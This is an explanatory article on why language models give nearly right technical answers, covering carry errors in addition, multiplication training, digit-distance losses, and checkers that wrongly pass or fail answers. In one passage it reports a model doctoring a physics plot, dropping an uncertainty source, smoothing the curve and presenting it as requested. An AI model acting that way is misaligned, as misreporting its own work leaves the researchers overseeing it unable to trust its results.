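# Nearly right technical answers from language models, and training for exact correctness

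## What a near miss is and how models are trained and graded

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, adds 48,271 and 36,954 and gets 85,125 instead of 85,225. It cites a real paper, "Attention Is All You Need", but dates it 2018 instead of 2017. It writes a program that correctly averages any list of numbers except an empty one, which makes the program divide by zero and crash. It writes a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, but one step assumes that no fraction squares to 2, which is the claim it is supposed to prove.

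A near miss is an answer that is close to the correct one in value, wording or structure but fails the exact standard the question sets. Because the standard depends on the question, nobody can identify a near miss from the answer alone. For example, 3.14 is the right answer to "What is π to two decimal places?" but a wrong answer to "What exactly is the area of a circle of radius 1?", which is π.

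Questions with a single correct value are usually graded by exact match, which means an answer passes only if it equals the correct answer or is provably equivalent to it. The grading instructions have to define what counts as equivalent. Those in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tell the grader to accept 0.5 for 1/2 and (x − 1)(x + 1) for x² − 1, and to fail any mismatch in numerical value or sign. An answer of 0.49 for 1/2 therefore fails.

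Wholly invented answers are not near misses, and neither are answers that are vague but true. A reader can correct the wrong year on a real paper with one search, but if nobody ever wrote the cited paper, there is no original to correct the reference against. "A bit over 85,000" correctly describes the sum above but doesn't give what the question asked for.

Deception is harder to separate from a near miss, because a deceptive answer can be as close to the truth as an honest mistake. The two differ in how the answer was produced. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in particle physics. Schwartz asked for a plot with an uncertainty band computed in the standard way. The model dropped one source of uncertainty that made the band too wide, adjusted the curve until it looked smooth, and presented the result as the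 plot Schwartz had requested. Whether a model can intend to deceive is disputed, but either way this plot belongs in a different category from a forgotten carry in arithmetic, because the model misreported its own procedure.

### How a model writes an answer

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, or one to three digits, so a model might handle 85,225 as "85", a comma and "225". From the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the computation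 again on the longer text.

A language model answers questions with the same loop. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" the likely next token is "Charles", and after "Charles" it is "Darwin".

Nothing in the loop goes back to change a token. Once the model has written a wrong digit, that digit is part of the text from which it computes the next one. (Models that reason at length before answering can write a correction further on, and often do.)

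Small chances of error also add up over a long answer. If a model gets each digit of a 20-digit number right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability 0.99²⁰, about 0.82. The chance of exactly one wrong digit is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, about 0.165, so roughly nine in ten wrong answers have a single wrong digit. Real errors are not independent, since a lost carry can spoil neighbouring digits too, but the calculation helps explain why, when a model is good at every part of an answer, its wrong answers tend to be near misses.

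### What each stage of training compares the answer with

The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the models first learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text in pretraining, followed by two much shorter rounds on selected text. Post-training, the later stages in which a model learns how to answer, used worked examples, then preferences, then automatic checks. For the larger version, the first part took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

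In pretraining, the comparison is with the token that actually came next in a piece of existing text. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Pretraining changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to reduce this loss, according to a textbook chapter from Manning.

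Truth comes into this only so far as the text is true. If a web page misdates a paper, the wrong year is the token to predict. The size of a mistake doesn't come into it either. When the text has a 7 and the model gave 7 a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 went to 8 or to "banana". (Even flawless text would leave some errors, by a proof that belongs with the case of unknown dates.)

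Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses using the same next-token loss, as described in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling which texts a model trained on. The loss now compares the model's predictions with one particular response, so it penalizes probability placed on a different but equally correct wording as much as probability placed on a mistake. A crucial digit is only one token among perhaps hundreds in that response.

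In preference training, a person, or a model imitating people's judgements, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to turn such choices into a score, and then train the language model to raise that score. Direct preference optimization, the method used for Olmo 3, skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Neither method requires a known correct answer. If both answers are wrong, the one that looks better is still preferred, and a judge who misses a wrong year cannot mark it down. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, also warns that people may inadvertently reward responses without promoting truthfulness.

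Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model writes several answers to one question. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with a stored correct one or, if the task is to write code, runs the code against a set of tests. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes the answers that score above their group's average more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the method's name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1.

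Here a sum with one wrong digit scores 0, the same as a blank page. Of the four signals, only this one separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as an exact question does. It is also the coarsest, because if every answer in a group scores 0, the model learns nothing from the question, however close some of the answers came. Some developers therefore give partial credit, a reward between zero and full marks for an answer that is partly or nearly right, which brings back the risk of rewarding near misses.

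### False passes and false fails

All of this assumes that the checker is right. A checker is the program, test suite, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct. It can accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail). The false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

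False fails can result from trivial differences in notation. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) audits its own scoring program, which rejected 90 − (25)/(2)π because the stored answer had the same fraction in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. That was the only rejection among 248 correct inputs, though 201 of those were copies of the stored answers.

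*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used checkers on 4,990 correct answers, rewritten in ways that cannot change their meaning. Any rejection is therefore a false fail, and no human has to judge it. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one popular library on its default setting, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer.

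The same audit found that one of the four checkers wrongly passes some near misses because it allows numbers to differ by one part in 10,000. It rejects 9,001 when the correct answer is 9,000, but accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. For correct answers of 10,000 or more, it accepted every off-by-one answer on which it returned a verdict. Xin trained no models, but a model trained against this checker would receive full reward for large whole numbers that are slightly wrong.

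Whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends largely on what it tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Replacing a rigid program with a more flexible judge can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but here it increased both.

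Failing a test or other partial check is good evidence that a solution is wrong, but a solution that passes may still have faults the check doesn't cover. The averaging program from the opening, for example, passes every test in a suite that contains no empty list. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from this asymmetry.

### Why a near miss can cost more than an obvious error

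Someone who asks for the sum of two five-digit numbers and gets 12 will discard the answer and lose only a few seconds, but a near miss tends to survive a quick look. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) lists plausible citations and mostly correct summaries among the things users fail to catch.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning from a model, some with planted errors. Those who flagged an error reported markedly less trust in the model than those who missed it, and those who missed it trusted the model about as much as if the reasoning had contained no errors. A reader's confidence in an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is free of errors.

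Having another model review the work may not help. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correctly answered maths solutions and changed one number in the middle of each to a near miss by shifting it by one or two, swapping two digits or altering a single digit. Three model judges approved 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. None of the judges was a leading lab's flagship model, and some of the altered numbers may have been in lines that nothing else depended on, since nobody checked this by hand. Still, a judge that approves solutions at nearly the same rate with and without an error is not detecting the error.

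When the near miss was only in the final answer, the three judges' approval rates fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. When the same wrong value also ran consistently through the working, two of the three rates rose again, to 25% and 54%, even though these solutions contained more errors. This was apparently because the working and the answer agreed.

A near miss also does harm when people build on it. Schwartz's physics project, the one with the doctored plot, contained an ordinary near miss too. The draft paper relied on a factorization formula, which breaks a hard prediction into pieces that can be calculated separately. The formula was wrong because the model had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz, who has written a textbook on quantum field theory, didn't notice at first, because the formula "looked good and was natural". All the later calculations and results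 depended on it. Schwartz took hours to find the problem, and the model then fixed it after one short instruction to derive the faulty piece again from first principles. A more crudely wrong formula would probably have failed its first comparison with a simulation.

Programmers describe something similar. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 66% said they run into AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said debugging AI-generated code takes more time (ADTmag, 2026). These are opinions rather than measurements of time spent, and coding tools have changed a lot since the survey.

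### The nine cases

Long addition is the simplest case for studying why a model gets a single digit wrong. For multiplication, the question is whether a different loss on wrong digits would remove such errors. For references, the question is how a model can name a real paper and still get its details wrong. When a model doesn't know a date, the question is why it would guess instead of abstaining, which means answering "I don't know".

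The case of human approval is about whether training on what people like makes wrong answers more persuasive. Maths questions with a stored answer show what a model learns when only the final result earns a reward, and computer code shows how much passing a test proves. For written proofs, the question is whether grading each step catches the false one. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. It can settle whether the steps are valid, but the theorem it checked may not be the one somebody meant to prove.

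## Long addition and answers wrong by one digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, rather than working from right to left and carrying a 1 as children learn to do. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these paths in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One path estimates the size of the sum. Its parts respond to rough facts, such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", and lead to "the sum is near 92". The other path finds only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

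When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, suggests that this happens because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do sums without such a guide. Someone looking for the source of a wrong digit therefore can't rely on the model's account of its method.

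The researchers did the tracing on a second network, which they trained to imitate part of the original model. It uses 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features affected which others on a given prompt, then altered the same features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

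In one of these checks, the "6 plus 9" feature also became active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. An addition error could apparently lead a model to cite a real paper with the wrong year.

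The method has major limitations. It gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the published cases are the successes. The stand-in copies the original model imperfectly, and it takes as given the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The model also gets 36 + 59 right, so the trace doesn't show how often the two paths fail to combine properly.

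It does suggest what such a failure would look like. If the estimate came out as 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, with the last digit right and the tens digit wrong. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found errors of this kind in counting. Past the length at which Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash counted reliably, it got the last digit right in 49 of 56 answers but the whole count right in only 9. Of the 47 wrong answers, 32 were exactly 100 too low. But counting is a different task from addition, and none of the other six model configurations made errors of exactly 100.

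### Sums of up to 100 digits

Two-digit sums are too easy to show much about errors. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested models on pairs of random numbers of equal length, with 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Answers were graded by exact match, but leniently about everything except the digits. The grading program removed commas and looked for the run of digits closest to the correct sum, so a reply containing both the right number and a wrong one passed.

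Accuracy still fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model that didn't run code, and most already made noticeable errors at 20 digits. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best of late 2026, so the error rates are out of date. Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers.

The first error is misalignment, in which the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. A model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5,555,550 and 123,456, and gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would meet this test about once in 50,000 tries.

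The second is the close-carry error, which happens when a column adds up to exactly 9 or exactly 10, counting anything carried into it. In 452 + 341 the tens add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 793. A model that carries anyway writes 893. In 452 + 351 the tens add up to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes 703 instead of 803. (Getting 85,125 for 48,271 + 36,954 also drops a carry, but from a column that adds up to 12. Such errors are much rarer.)

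| Model | Errors that are misalignments or close carries | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Only close-carry errors are near misses in the ordinary sense, because they usually leave the answer off by a digit or so. A single misalignment can make the whole number wrong. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Two models with similar scores can therefore differ a good deal in how hard their errors are to spot.

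Misalignment seems to be related to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, leaving one or two digits at the end unless the length is a multiple of three. On the longer sums, GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned a sum, they most often shifted it by three places, which is one full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which give each digit its own token, typically shifted it by one. But these single-digit models made more misalignment errors overall, so the problem may come from mixing tokens of different lengths rather than from long tokens themselves.

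Close carries are hard for a different reason. A model writes the answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. In 4,444 + 5,555, every column adds up to 9 and the answer is 9,999. If the first number is 4,445 instead, the answer is 10,000, so the model has to take the last digits of both numbers into account to get the first digit of the answer right.

Writing the lowest digit first would remove most of this difficulty. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, when two digits add up to 9, a 0 in the answer below them means a carry came out of that column, and a 9 means none did. The model therefore needs only the neighbouring column to work out the carry for its next step. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey with some tests of its own, reports near-perfect addition from models trained on reversed numbers from the start. Developers can't easily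 add this to a large model after pretraining.

### How small risks compound

Bie and colleagues also asked whether one close-carry error makes another more likely. Their simplest model says no. As in the earlier example of a 20-digit number, slips are independent, but they happen only at close carries, each time with probability p. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

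(1 − p)ⁿ

About one column in five is a close carry, so a sum with 15 of them typically has 75 digits. If the chance p of an error at each close carry is 0.05, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. To get 99% of these sums right, a model could make an error at no more than about one in 1,500 close carries.

To test the idea, the researchers picked sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p for each model to match its overall error rate. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. Under the formula, the probability of i successes followed by a failure is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts often followed this closely, most closely for Gemma 3 27B, though several models did better than predicted on the last close carry. The errors were generally scattered slips, whereas a model that had learned a wrong rule for carrying would nearly always fail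 at the first opportunity.

### Carrying as noisy rounding

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes an explanation for why columns of 9 and 10 are so much riskier than the rest. It suggests that the model makes an imprecise estimate of a continuous quantity and then rounds it down, rather than handling a carry as a whole number. The paper studies Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads every digit as its own token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

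The continuous quantity is the carry potential, Φ. For any column of the sum,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. Take the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136. The tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives 1, which is the correct carry.

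The model, on this account, works with Φ + ε, where ε is a random error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It rounds that down instead. Usually this makes no difference. An error occurs when ε pushes the estimate across a whole number, and the chance of that is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the fractional part of Φ, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the risk of missing a carry and the second is the risk of a false one.

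If σ is 0.05 and Φ is 0.98, the correct carry is 0, but an upward error of 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations, turns it into 1. Q(0.4) is about 0.34, so the model makes a false carry about a third of the time. At Φ = 1.5, the whole numbers on both sides are ten standard deviations away, so the chance of an error is practically zero.

In one mistake from the study, the model added 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401 and wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions column, where the model wrote 9 instead of 8. The last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, so Φ there is 0.899, and the formula gives a false carry a probability of about 2%. The answer is off by 101,000 in more than a trillion, an error few readers would notice.

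The formula also accounts for the close carries in Google's study. When a column adds up to 9, Φ for the column to its left lies between 0.9 and 1, and when it adds up to 10, Φ lies between 1 and 1.1. These ranges are on either side of 1, where rounding down changes the carry.

Across all the sums, the rate of off-by-one errors rose sharply near whole-number values of Φ and dropped in between. With σ fitted to these errors at about 0.05, the formula explained 80% of the variation (R² = 0.80), a good fit for one adjustable parameter. The "noise" that σ measures is the blur in the network's estimate. It doesn't come from random choice of digits, because the model always wrote its most likely token.

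Wen and colleagues tested whether the model uses anything like Φ, which a good fit alone wouldn't show, by changing its internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each token. They averaged the activations for cases where the answer digit was 4 with a carry of 1, did the same for 5 with a carry of 2, and took the direction from one average to the other. Then they shifted the activations in individual cases along that direction. A wrong 5 at Φ = 1.96 flipped to the correct 4 after a shift of about 0.1, and a wrong 4 at Φ = 2.00 flipped after about 0.3. Two correct digits further from the boundary, at 1.62 and 2.36, needed about 0.5 to flip. This order is mostly what the theory predicts, but these are four illustrative cases.

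Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran a stricter test on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and could read carries from its activations but couldn't reliably control them. Dalton replaced activations with those from a matched sum with the opposite carry, and on 64 pairs of sums this never produced the complete answer that the changed carry implied. A second method, which learns what part of an activation to swap, produced that answer in at most 12.5% of cases. These results may not conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who intervened at the final layer, just before the model chose a digit, and checked only whether that digit changed. Dalton also required every other digit to stay correct. Still, a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a researcher can read from its activations.

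When the model gives a wrong answer, its activations still contain part of the right one. Wen and colleagues trained two small programs to estimate the column total and Φ from the activations. Their method replaced the model's digit if no carry within 0.1 of the estimated Φ could explain it. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of completely correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and left about 98% of the right ones unchanged. The model's errors come much more from carrying than from adding up columns. Supplying the true carry instead of an estimate made 96.0% of digits correct, while supplying the true column total made only 90.5% correct.

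It is uncertain how far this extends. Most of the analysis concerns one small model adding three numbers, and the first and last digits of its answers don't follow the pattern. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same rise in errors near whole numbers, with a somewhat looser fit, but both also read numbers one digit at a time. A model with three-digit tokens may not work the same way. The blur also grows with the number of addends, with a fitted σ of 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the risk of error is almost 5% even at the safest value of Φ.

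Nor does it seem to be an unavoidable feature of such networks. In small models that did nothing but addition, an under-trained version made the same boundary errors, while a fully trained one kept its internal states for different digits more clearly apart. (Whether a penalty that reflects the size of a digit error would help is a question for multiplication.)

### Written working, calculators and code

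The easiest remedy is to let the model write out its working, and post-training affects how much this helps. Dalton compared three successive versions of Olmo 3 on sums of two, four and six digits. Only the last version, which had been trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gained significantly from working step by step, by 6.2 percentage points, though its gain did not differ significantly from the first version's. Its written working also helped the two earlier versions when Dalton gave it to them. But on six-digit sums the last version often failed to stop writing, and the comparison leaves out unfinished answers.

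Ni tested newer models on 44 kinds of number task, including addition. When the inputs were longer than the standard range, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer 40.2% of the time, although it got 65.2% of the digits right. On these longer inputs, reasoning at length raised Gemini 3's score from 63.4% to 85.0% but used 21 times as many tokens. On the shorter inputs, it lowered the score from 92.5% to 86.4%. These figures need some caution because, in the same evaluation, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning solved only 26.4% of a set of grade-school word problems, which is so low that the set-up may partly explain it.

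Using a calculator works better than any of this. In Google's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually computed the sum with a short Python program when it could run code, and only this set-up stayed accurate as the numbers grew. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result wrongly. Bie and colleagues accept that tools can probably fix addition, but they doubt that developers can make general systems reliable by fixing one weakness at a time. That objection hardly matters to someone who only wants a sum, but it matters more when the arithmetic is part of another task, as in the *Polymer* reference, where nothing in the text looks like a sum.

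*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model may work out an easy product itself, because calling a tool seems unnecessary, and get it wrong.

A model can give a wrong answer even after a tool has returned the right one. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, examined open models that write and run code while solving maths problems. One model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached through its own reasoning. Ignored tool results of this kind made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four test sets, according to an audit by another language model.

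The model's code may answer a different question from the one set, so the model should not always trust the tool's result. Xu and colleagues instead used the average probability the model had given to the tokens of its code. When this was high, they inserted an instruction to accept the result, and otherwise an instruction to think again. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. For plain addition, the code is a single line and there is little reason to doubt it.

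In longer problems, models can make other errors besides arithmetic ones. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) studied models predicting a program's output. After the researchers gave each model a verified result and the correct part of its reasoning, about 40% of the computation errors remained. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) used Countdown puzzles, in which a solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were common with both three and four numbers, but planning errors, which a calculator can't correct, were much more frequent with four.

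## Multiplication and the loss on wrong digits

A network can get most of the digits right when it multiplies two four-digit numbers and still get nearly every answer wrong. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, from scratch on 80,800 such problems, using the ordinary next-token loss. It had only two layers and had to write the eight-digit answer directly, lowest digit first, without any working. After 13 passes through the data it stopped improving, with about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the answers, and continuing to 60 passes made no difference.

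The network was large enough for the task. The same design reached 100% when the researchers first trained it on written working and then removed eight tokens of that working at each stage, until only the question and the answer remained. This method, called implicit chain-of-thought, forces a model to do internally the steps it used to write down.

With ordinary training, the network quickly learned the lowest two digits of the answer and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between.

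### Why the middle digits are hard

Take 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965. In long multiplication, every column k, counting from 0 at the right, has a running total:

tₖ = (sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from column k − 1)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers. The answer digit is the last digit of tₖ, and the rest carries into the next column.

For the thousands digit, the products are 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5, which add up to 48. Adding the carry of 1 gives 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. The carry of 1 depends on six more products in the three columns to the right, so this digit needs ten products in all. The last digit of the answer needs only 1 × 5. The first digit is also fairly easy, because 8,000 × 5,000 is already 40 million. Multiplication also produces larger carries than addition. A carry is at most 1 when adding two numbers, but it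 reaches 35 in 9,999 × 9,999.

Having only some of the products hardly helps, since one missing term can change the last digit of the sum to almost anything. That may be why training, which works by small improvements, stalled. Bai and colleagues checked what the networks had learned by changing one digit in the question and measuring how much the prediction for each answer digit changed. In the network with ordinary training, some digits that should have affected the middle of the answer had little influence on it. The successful network had learned these connections. It stored products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them when needed.

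A 12-layer network did no better, with about 1% of answers and 80% of digits right, and it got stuck at the same digits. Bai and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't help, but they also cite an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%. A much larger model may therefore do much better, even if a few more layers make no difference.

To get training unstuck, they added an auxiliary loss, a second penalty alongside the usual one. They attached a simple readout to two of the network's attention heads, the parts that fetch information from other positions, and trained it to predict the running total:

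loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (predicted tₖ − true tₖ)²

The weight λ sets how much the second penalty counts. With it, the two-layer network got 99% of answers right without training on written working. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. The extra penalty trained it to collect the distant products before doing so improved its answers. This penalty also rewards closeness, but to the running total, where an estimate of 47 for 49 is real progress. The method is limited to tasks where somebody knows the right intermediate quantity.

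### How a good average hides a wrong answer

Suppose a model writes a four-digit answer and gets three of the digits right 99% of the time and the other one 50% of the time, independently. On average it gets 86.75% of digits right. The chance that the whole answer is right is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.485

so the answer is wrong more often than not.

The training loss looks even better. If the model's probabilities match these rates, the loss is 0.01 on each of the three good digits and 0.69 on the bad one, an average of 0.18. A model that gave every correct digit a probability of 83% would have the same average. If the four digits come at the end of a 100-token response, and the model is almost certain of the other 96 tokens, the average falls to 0.007. Such a low average makes the errors hard to see, but the four digits' losses add up to 0.72, and e^(−0.72) is about 0.485, the chance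 of a fully correct answer.

In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the gap was wider. If each of the eight digits were independently right 81% of the time, about 19% of answers (0.81⁸) would be right, but the network got about 1% right. For a given average digit accuracy, fewer answers are right when the errors are concentrated in a few digits, because almost every answer then has an error in one of those digits.

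### Is the layout to blame?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication only seems to need information from many distant positions because researchers write it as a single line of text. When long multiplication is worked out on paper, each step involves neighbouring digits.

Wei writes the two numbers in binary and puts the product of every pair of bits in a grid. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1. They slide diagonally into one column, where they add up to 1, 2 and 1 from the lowest place upwards. The 2 becomes 0 and carries 1. This turns the next 1 into a 2, which also becomes 0 and carries 1. The result is 1001, or 9. A cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell repeatedly updates based on its neighbours, can carry out all these steps with one local rule.

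Wei's automaton learned the rule with 321 adjustable parameters. It trained for 15 seconds on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and then got every test product right at lengths up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits.

This result is striking, but the setup made the automaton's task much easier. The grid already contains every product of two bits before the network starts, and the training examples were single steps computed with the correct rule. The network therefore never had to learn which digits belong together, which is where ordinary training failed. The grid is not enough by itself, because five other networks, three of them transformers, learned the single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids. Wei accepts this and argues that the layout and the type of network have to match. The experiments cover only binary numbers, and the method needs more computation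 than a transformer as the numbers grow.

A much smaller change of layout does work for transformers. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications, written highest digit first. Putting a space between digits raised exact-match accuracy from 1% to 89%, with the ordinary loss and no intermediate steps written out. The model still learned the middle digits last, and the remaining errors were almost always off by one.

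The researchers suggest that the space gives the model a position used only to prepare the next digit. To test this, they replaced the model's internal state at one such position with the state from a problem with a different carry. For one middle column, the answer digit changed to fit the new carry in 84% of cases. They haven't ruled out other ways the spaces might help, such as giving the model more positions in which to compute. The 89% is the best of three runs with spaces (the others reached 80% and 78%), compared with a single run without them. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by chance differences between runs, and it means that a model can learn the middle digits with the ordinary loss under the right conditions.

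With written working, the same model reached 100%. But working helps only if each step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model that split 983 × 43 into six products and got all six right. It then had to add 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9 in a single step, and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

### Errors that keep odd and even apart

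Multiplication errors also look different from the carry errors in addition. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 problems, from one-digit products up to three digits times four, and asked for only the answer, with no working. The noisy-rounding formula that described addition errors well failed here. On two-digit products, it fitted the errors of Qwen3.5-2B, a model from Alibaba, worse than a flat line.

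Instead, this model tended to replace odd digits with other odd digits and even digits with other even digits. Of the 3,542 wrong digits it wrote in the tens column, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit. Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. In the two highest columns, however, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one.

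The model may represent a digit's parity separately from the rest of its identity, and more reliably. That fits what Bai and colleagues saw inside their successful network, where the main direction of variation separated even digits from odd ones. But Bolton and colleagues looked only at answers, so this explanation remains a guess. The effect was also weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, while a Llama and a Gemma model were at chance.

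The wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were off by only 1.1% on average, so most would survive a rough check of their size.

### Losses that measure distance

Cross-entropy treats every wrong digit alike, which seems wasteful when 5 is so much closer to 4 than 9 is. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, therefore proposed the Number Token Loss, a penalty that grows with the numerical distance from the correct digit. If pⱼ is the probability the model gives to digit j, and y is the correct digit, the two main variants are

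distance loss = Σ pⱼ |j − y|

squared-error loss = (Σ pⱼ j − y)²

The distance loss, which they call the Wasserstein variant, multiplies the probability of each digit by how far off it is. The squared-error loss works out the average digit the model predicts and compares that with the correct one. Suppose the correct digit is 4:

| Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Distance loss | Squared-error loss |
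|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 4, half on 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half on 4, half on 9 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Half on 3, half on 5 | infinite | 1 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same cross-entropy, but the distance loss is 0.5 × 1 in one and 0.5 × 5 in the other.

The last row exposes a flaw in the squared-error variant. A model that is certain the digit is 3 or 5 can never be right, but its average is exactly 4, so it gets a perfect score. Zausinger and colleagues point out the problem themselves and prefer the distance loss, which is zero only when all the probability is on the correct digit. They also keep cross-entropy in the total:

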